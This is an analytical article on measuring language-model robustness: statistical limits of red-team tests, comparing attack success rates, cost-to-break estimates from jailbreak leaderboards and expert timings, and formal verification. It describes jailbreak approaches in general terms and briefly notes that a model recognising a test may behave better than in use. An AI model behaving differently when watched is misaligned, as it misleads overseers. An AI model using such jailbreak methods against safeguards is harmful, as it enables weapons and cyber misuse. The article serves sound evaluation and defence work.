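Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do a hundred times as much harm as a needless delay, and the model starts out as likely to be unsafe as safe, then the null result has to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100 before release makes sense.

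Solving the formula for the failure rate gives the lowest rate that a given number of trials can usefully test. If an auditor can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a null result cannot even halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that auditors should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such failures and rely on other evidence.

The floor depends on the settings, though. Cutting the odds a hundredfold raises it to about 9 in 100,000, and comparing the unsafe system with one that never fails lowers it to about 0.7 in 100,000. The budget of 100,000 is also an assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew over three million answers from each of five small models, but it did so by repeating 313 requests, not by using three million independent prompts. A larger budget lowers the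 floor only in proportion, so ruling out failures ten times as rare takes ten times as many trials.

Under Kaur's method, a successful attack can also count as evidence that a system is acceptable. In a test of 520 prompts, about five attacks would be expected to succeed on an unsafe system with a 1% rate, and about three on an acceptable system with a 0.5% rate, so a single success favors the acceptable system. That inference is correct for the average rate, but it would not reassure a developer worried about reusable jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one that works reliably.

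### Separating safe systems from unsafe ones

The same calculation works for adaptive campaigns if we replace the failure rates with the campaign's chance of success, $q_1$ against an unsafe system and $q_0$ against an acceptable one. The table is adapted from Kaur's invented examples. Its last column shows how much a failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is unsafe.

| Test | Success against an unsafe system | Success against an acceptable system | Reduction in the odds |
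|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3-fold |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 9-fold |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6-fold |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | None |

If an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both acceptable and unacceptable systems, its failure is due to chance and gives no information about which kind of system it faced. One campaign that separates the two kinds well provides more evidence than five that barely do. Kaur therefore considers an attack success rate on its own a poor measure of a test's value.

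Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a system that the auditor knows to be breakable. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran offers a rough substitute, because the automated search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that people had shown to be breakable. Assume that a new system either resembles those 29 or is unbreakable. If the same search failed against it, the odds that it was breakable would fall by a factor of about three, so an auditor who began at even odds should still put the chance that it is breakable at 24%. The chance would be higher if the new system's weaknesses were harder to find than those in the contest.

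A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in use. The control would then make the test look more sensitive than it is, and the null result should carry less weight than the formula gives it.

The rate $q_0$ is harder to measure because doing so requires a system known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on $q_0$ instead, which is conservative.

### Random trials and a searching attacker

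Everything so far concerns attempts of the kind the auditor made. Suppose that one prompt in a million breaks a model, and an auditor tries 100,000 prompts at random. The probability of finding none that work is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

The auditor would then correctly report an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the share of random prompts that work. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random, and one whose search raises the hit rate ten-thousandfold needs about 100 tries on average to succeed.

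A bound on random trials carries over to a searching attacker only if something limits how far the search can concentrate on promising prompts. If the attacker's method makes no prompt more than $M$ times as likely as it was in the auditor's test, then

$$p_{\text{attacker}} \le M\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

With $M=10{,}000$, 100,000 trials without a successful attack bound the attacker's success rate at 30% per try, and lowering that bound to 1% would take three million such trials. For an attacker who already knows a working prompt, $M$ may be too large for any test to compensate for, and nobody can calculate $M$ for an attack method that does not exist yet.

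Rewording a request can make a harmful answer ten thousand times more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to defeat the target's defences. For a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would answer the original harmfully with probability $1.4\times10^{-7}$ and the worst rewording with probability $1.4\times10^{-3}$. Getting a harmful answer would take about seven million attempts on average by repeating the original, but at most about 18,000 by cycling through all 25 rewordings without knowing which was worst.

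The exact ratio is uncertain. The team estimated each probability from 1,000 samples with a method described below, and their check by ordinary sampling used 10,000, far too few to confirm a probability as small as $10^{-7}$. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also tends to exaggerate the maximum. Ordinary sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner, so their higher probability of doing so is not in doubt.

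### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing attack success rates between systems or between attacks is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately. They found published comparisons that fail each condition.

Huang and colleagues compared an attack that varies a model's sampling settings with GCG, which uses gradients to optimise a string of characters added to the prompt. They reported success rates of 89% for the first attack and 31% for GCG. But the first attack drew 392 answers to each request and a scoring model picked the most harmful, while GCG got one answer. An attack that succeeds on 1% of answers has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. The two rates therefore do not show which attack is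 better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a highly random setting. They counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful, and 83% were. In an earlier study of the same requests, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, and the best scored 88% with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

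Some of the requests labeled harmful were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests labeled as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity, the team judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A model that answers harmless requests like these gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

Mistakes by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

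$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks as successes ($t=0.76$) and wrongly labels 16% of failed attacks as successes ($f=0.16$). On the second, $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

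The same formula applies to the zero-failure bound. If the judge recognises only half of all successful attacks, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles, to about 1.1% for 520 prompts with no detected failures.

### Predicting success after more attempts

Comparing attacks at a fixed number of attempts can still mislead, because the ranking may change when attackers try more often. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

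They developed a way to predict the success rate after $N$ attempts from a smaller number $n$. Each harmful request has its own probability of success per attempt, and they assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$ this gives

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $\text{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, and $a$, which they fit to the data, is smaller when more requests are very hard to break. If an attack breaks 60% of requests in 100 attempts and $a=0.4$, the formula predicts 84% in 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

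The fit holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also predicts that every attack will eventually break nearly every request. This prediction follows from the choice of a Beta distribution, which gives the attack some chance of success on every request. The data cannot show whether a request that survived 100 attempts is impossible to break or would break after a million more.

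### Extrapolating to rare failures

A developer who has tested only 900 queries may also want to know how bad the worst of 90,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) approaches this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Their method starts from the fact that a model's answers are partly random, so even a query that has failed every time has some probability of producing harmful content. They measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. If the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extremes usually approach, then

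$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-b}$$

for some constants $C$ and $b$. Jones and colleagues fit these to the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve. As an illustration, suppose that $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ at 100 queries and $10^{-6}$ at 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it should shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. That gives $10^{-4.5}$ at 10,000 queries and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, at 100,000.

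The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but developers can still use the forecasts as a warning of a problem that no test query has revealed.

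Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is cheap to compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from it, and correct for the change:

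$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. An answer that the unsafe model is a thousand times as likely to give therefore has a weight of one thousandth. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe model rarely does.

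Other methods break a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each reached one time in ten from the stage before, and a program can estimate the probability of each stage from a modest number of samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the activations of very small models, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. They note that some earlier methods often return exactly zero for events this rare, because they never find an input that triggers the event. An auditor could mistake such a zero for safety, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related idea on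 larger models, repeatedly shifting sampling toward partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

All these methods estimate how often something happens under a stated distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that finding one input that causes a failure does not show how often failures occur. Knowing the rate also does not show how easily someone could find such an input. Jones and colleagues consider optimising for failures as an alternative to forecasting, and note that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and miss real ones.

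Forecasts from a sample are most reliable when the new queries come from the same source. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%, but they had split the requests at random. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same generator and assumed that attackers do not adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

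Their own experiments show that risk estimates depend on who writes the queries. In one example comparing queries written by two Claude models, the worst-case risk was higher for one writer and also grew faster with the number of queries. A forecast fitted to one writer's queries would have been wrong for the other's, although neither writer was adapting to the target. An attacker with a new method is in effect another writer, and the developer has none of that writer's queries to fit a forecast to.

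## Measuring robustness by the cost of breaking it

A component that someone can break may still be safe in practice if breaking it takes more effort than it is worth. Security engineers therefore rate a defence by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to defeat it, which can be measured in money, hours, queries or computation. Chip evaluators similarly award points for attack potential. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that tests of language models need such a measure too. The attack success rate can be the same for a model that complies at once and one that refuses nine times before giving in.

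Attackers can choose the cheapest method, so the work factor of a component $h$ is a minimum:

$$W(h)=\min_{A}\,C(A,h).$$

Here $C(A,h)$ is the average cost of breaking $h$ with method $A$, and the minimum is taken over every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on $W$, but a failed search doesn't give a lower bound, because an untried method may have a low cost.

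### What it cost to break four language models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a ranking of four leading language models by the cost of getting past their safeguards. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes 67 jailbreak techniques, including role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding a request. The team adapted most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined the techniques under rules that allowed over 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 combinations that the program drew at random and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

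The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

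| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The two low prices are solid upper bounds, at least for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI calculated each price by dividing its spending on the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The prices do not apply to every domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to break Grok 4.5 in all domains, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

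An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one. They corrected for near-duplicates, since slight variants of the same idea are not really separate discoveries. They assumed that the attacker tests each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining combinations on about a hundred. Outside biology, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who used the same techniques on the same models but skipped the eight-request screen would pay about five to eleven times as much.

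Both calculations give the same answer for which model is cheaper to break, but different answers for which domain is. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain in the announcement, at $24, but its most expensive apart from biology by the second method, at $206. The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of the difference. A buyer could reasonably rely on the ranking of the models, but the dollar figures are not exact.

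Scoring errors probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. Three automated judges scored the answers. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the qualifying score of 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because the expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. The errors also don't explain the clean results for Claude and GPT very well, because people checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on earlier versions of those two models and found no real successes after a second review.

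### A minimum standard and skilled attackers

FAR.AI also turned its list of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known or easily discovered combinations of these techniques when someone asks for help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Other developers already use defences that achieve this, so Timm and colleagues regard failure as proof that a model lacks state-of-the-art security. Although they do not regard a pass as proof that a model is secure, the standard could help a government department rule out the weakest products before it buys a model.

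The cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the attacker's skill, even among attackers who use the same techniques. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, and mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also exposed.

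This test included no attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much, although they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that meant three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the work would cost $12,000, less than the supposed minimum of $14,000.

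### Where the $14,000 comes from

A search that finds no working attack can still give a lower bound on the average cost of finding one by random search. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 combinations at random, pays $5 to test each, and finds none that works. By the zero-failure bound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than $3/3{,}000$, or 0.1%, of all combinations work. If a share $p$ works, random search takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so an attacker who samples in the same way would need more than 1,000 attempts on average, at a cost of more than $5,000.

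The auditor spent $15,000 to establish a minimum of $5,000. This ratio is always about three to one, since $n$ failed tests at a price of $c$ each give a minimum average cost of

$$\frac{c}{3/n}=\frac{nc}{3}.$$

So when a search finds nothing, the resulting price depends only on how much the auditor spent. That price is also an average, so an attacker may pay less. If exactly 0.1% of combinations work, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding one within the first 100 attempts, for $500 or less.

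FAR.AI's calculation is more elaborate but has the same core. Leaving out the correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is

$$c \times m \times \frac{n}{w},$$

where $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $m$ the average number of attempts spent on each combination, $n$ the number of combinations, and $w$ the estimated number of them that would pass both the screen and the full test. If none of them works, $w$ is zero and the cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues then set $w$ to 3, the same 3 as in the zero-failure bound. The result was $14,200.

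They report the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found no working jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 in cyber and Grok 4.5 in biology both get this figure, so it doesn't indicate whether one is better defended than the other. Many working jailbreaks may also remain. Finding none in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations.

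Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the calculation covers only the average cost of one kind of search. The announcement is more careful, limiting the estimate to attackers who search "in this way" and calling the result "not a certificate of safety".

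### Why a different method can cost far less

If each combination in the invented test consists of four choices with ten options each, there are 10,000 combinations. If exactly one of them works, an auditor who tests 3,000 random ones has a 74% chance of finding nothing, so the clean result would be unsurprising. Random search would take 10,000 attempts on average and cost $50,000.

Suppose the model's replies reveal when one of the four choices is right, perhaps because the refusal becomes less firm. An attacker can then get the first choice right in at most ten attempts and all four within 40, for no more than $200. The auditor's minimum of $5,000, though correct for the first attacker, is 25 times too high for this one, even though both face the same model, combinations and price per attempt. An attacker with a technique outside the 10,000 combinations might pay even less.

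Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Timm and colleagues tested it in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, using either the random or the expert combinations. Earlier that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed one in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. Six hours of work costs $600 at the same assumed wage. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The updates may have blocked the attack by the time FAR.AI ran its test.

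### Hours of expert work

AISI often measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the first model in 10 minutes and needed over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

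The first time is short partly because the experts used an attack that was already public, and the 10 minutes don't include the work of devising it. For the second model, they had to invent an attack, which is included in the seven hours. Both times fairly reflect what an attacker would have had to do at the time.

Chance matters too, because each figure comes from a single success. Suppose, as a crude model, that an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, no matter how long they have already searched. Two measured times with the same underlying average would then differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Experts' times probably vary less than this model implies, so the second model was very likely harder to break, but the true ratio of average times could be far from 40.

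In a talk on these results, Xander Davies of AISI called time a "pretty rough metric", but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes differences too large to ignore. Among recent models from different companies, the time to break a model ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who quotes only the biology figure could therefore give a very misleading impression of the whole product.

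Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. Buyers therefore have little reason to expect the most capable model to be the hardest to break.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, a measure that, unlike hours or dollars, doesn't depend on who does the work or what a supplier charges. A model with $N$ parameters performs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The total includes operations by the target model, any second model that writes the attacks, and the judge that scores the answers. The team then plots the share of requests broken against the number of operations used, and records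 how many operations an attack needs to break half of the requests.

They tried three kinds of attack on small open models, with up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests. The first inserts the request into ready-made templates, the second has another model rewrite it after each failure, and the third uses the target's gradients to optimise a string of characters. The table gives some results for the first and third, measured in trillions of operations.

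| Model | Templates: cost of breaking half | Templates: success rate | Gradients: cost of breaking half | Gradients: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 86% | Never reached half | 36% |
| The same with extra safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

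The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, mostly because the larger model is about 15 times as big and the compute for each step grows roughly in proportion to the target's size. An attacker would use templates instead, which take less than three times as much compute against the larger model as against the smaller one. The work factor depends only on the attack in each row that takes the least compute.

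Extra safety training modestly raised the cost of breaking Qwen3, from 21.2 to 24.5, but it also made the gradient attack much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while gradient attacks produce text unlike anything in that training. Developers would have missed this new weakness if they had measured only templates, and would have concluded that the training did harm if they had measured only the gradient attack.

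Attackers can also do the heavy computation on a different model from the one they target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised character strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on Qwen3-8B, which is about 16 times as large. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation hardly helped. That success rate is poor for an attacker who needs reliable answers, but it may be enough to get a single answer.

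None of these attacks needed much compute. Even the gradient attack took at most about three minutes per request on one graphics processor. The study did not include attacks adapted to a defence, which Ehghaghi and colleagues expect would reduce the compute needed. Their method is useful for comparing attacks on equal terms, but, like measuring dollars or hours, it does not give a lower bound on what a successful attack requires.

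### How prices go out of date

The effort needed to break a system can collapse in a day if someone publishes the attack. Until then, it may fall more gradually as AI takes over the skilled work. In February 2026, AISI released Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for attacks, an estimate of expert hours no longer reflects the resources an attacker needs.

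Progress in cyberattacks gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need. By mid-2025, AI models working alone succeeded about half the time on tasks of just over an hour. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months. Growth from one hour to seven takes $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ doublings, or about 22 months at the first rate and 13 at the second. Developing a jailbreak is a different task, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that a seven-hour barrier could lose much of its value within a year or two.

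Later models did better than either trend predicted. Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built to test hacking skills. A year earlier, models still had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of AISI's networks.

The companies that run the most capable models could refuse to help attackers, but that would only briefly delay the fall in prices. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

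The developer controls some of an attacker's costs. It sets the price of queries to its own model, so cheaper AI elsewhere does not reduce what the attacker pays for them. It can also close suspicious accounts, which adds a cost that FAR.AI's figures leave out. Gleave considers account bans weak at present because resellers offer replacements cheaply, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit from every new customer.

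Automation also helps defenders, because a developer can use the same search tools to find weaknesses before release. After a decade of doubting that anyone could solve adversarial robustness, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful projects over a long conversation. The attacker has to communicate a harmful goal to the model and keep it working towards that goal for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. Gleave is less hopeful about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses, which are common in cybersecurity. Davies is more cautious about defence in general, because AISI's attackers have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

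## Mathematical certificates for a stated set of inputs

A new attack method can invalidate attack test results and cost estimates, but not a formal certificate. Every attack on a trained model, however original, ends with the attacker submitting an input. If someone has proved that the component answers correctly for every input in a perturbation set $U(x)$, any attack that submits an input from that set fails.

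A mathematical proof can settle cases where a search for attacks is misleading. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make the network misclassify a picture of an eight. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a two.

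### Bounding a network layer by layer

Interval bound propagation works out the range of values that each neuron in a network can take. Consider an invented malware detector with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two neurons:

$$a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=a-4.5\,b.$$

The detector flags an app as malicious if the score $s$ is above zero. One malicious app has both inputs equal to 1, which gives $a=2$, $b=0$ and $s=2$. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, so that both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Their sum is then between 1.8 and 2.2, and their difference between −0.2 and 0.2. The neurons replace negative values with zero, so $a$ is at least 1.8 and $b$ is at most 0.2. The score is therefore at least $1.8-4.5\times0.2=0.9$, so the detector flags the app for all of the infinitely many changes the attacker could make within this limit.

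The same calculation works for a layer of any size. If the layer has weights $W$ and offsets $c$, and its inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the max step have

$$\mu' = W\mu + c,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

If the attacker can change each input by 0.2, the method cannot certify robustness, even though no attack exists. Now $a$ is at least 1.6 and $b$ is at most 0.4, so the lower bound on the score is $1.6-1.8=-0.2$. This bound combines the smallest $a$, which requires $x_1=x_2=0.8$, with the largest $b$, which requires $x_1=1.2$ and $x_2=0.8$, but $x_1$ cannot have both values at once. Interval bounds are sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim, but incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a true one.

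### Splitting into cases

A complete verifier can settle every question of this kind, given enough time. It does so by treating separately the cases where a neuron is on or off:

- If $x_1\le x_2$, then $b=0$, and the score equals $a$, which is at least 1.6.
- If $x_1>x_2$, then $b=x_1-x_2$, and the score equals $5.5x_2-3.5x_1$. This is at least $5.5\times0.8-3.5\times1.2=0.2$.

The score is positive in both cases, so the detector is safe against changes of up to 0.2. With changes of 0.25, the score in the second case is −0.25 at $x_1=1.25$ and $x_2=0.75$, which is a real attack. Interval bounds can certify this app against changes of up to about 0.18, and splitting raises this to the true limit of about 0.22.

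The second case also gave a better bound because it expressed the score in terms of the inputs, which ruled out the impossible combination. Modern verifiers similarly bound each neuron in the network above and below by linear functions of the inputs. They combine this with branch and bound, in which the verifier splits on one uncertain neuron, bounds both halves, sets aside any half it can prove safe, and splits the rest again.

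A network with 30 uncertain neurons has up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, cases to check. Good bounds resolve most of them early, but no known method avoids very long calculations in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying such properties is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks usually use sound but incomplete methods.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

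Developers of these tools compete each year in VNN-COMP, where each tool must prove or refute claims about given neural networks within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

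The 94% success rate may not carry over to real networks, because people propose the problems with the time limits in mind and most of the networks are small. The networks in one group have 300 neurons each, and many others have fewer than a few million parameters. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool won in 2025 with 2,575 solved problems. The increase does not measure progress because the problems differed.

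Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The table gives results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and 10,000 images per network. TinyImageNet is a collection of small images in 200 classes.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
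|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The first two rows show that a larger network can be harder to verify. The wide network is more accurate, but the verifier certified fewer of its answers because it ran out of time more than twice as often. If all the unfinished cases were safe, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Across all six networks, the verifier spent the equivalent of 35 days on cases it never settled.

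Certified training also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Classifiers trained without it get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 57% for the networks in the third and fourth rows. Certified accuracy at that larger budget has improved slowly. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% in 2018, 3.5 points below the best figure in the table.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method can certify much larger networks because it never analyses their neurons. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier $f$ on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

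$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p>\tfrac12$, then no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Length here means ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function, which gives the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies.

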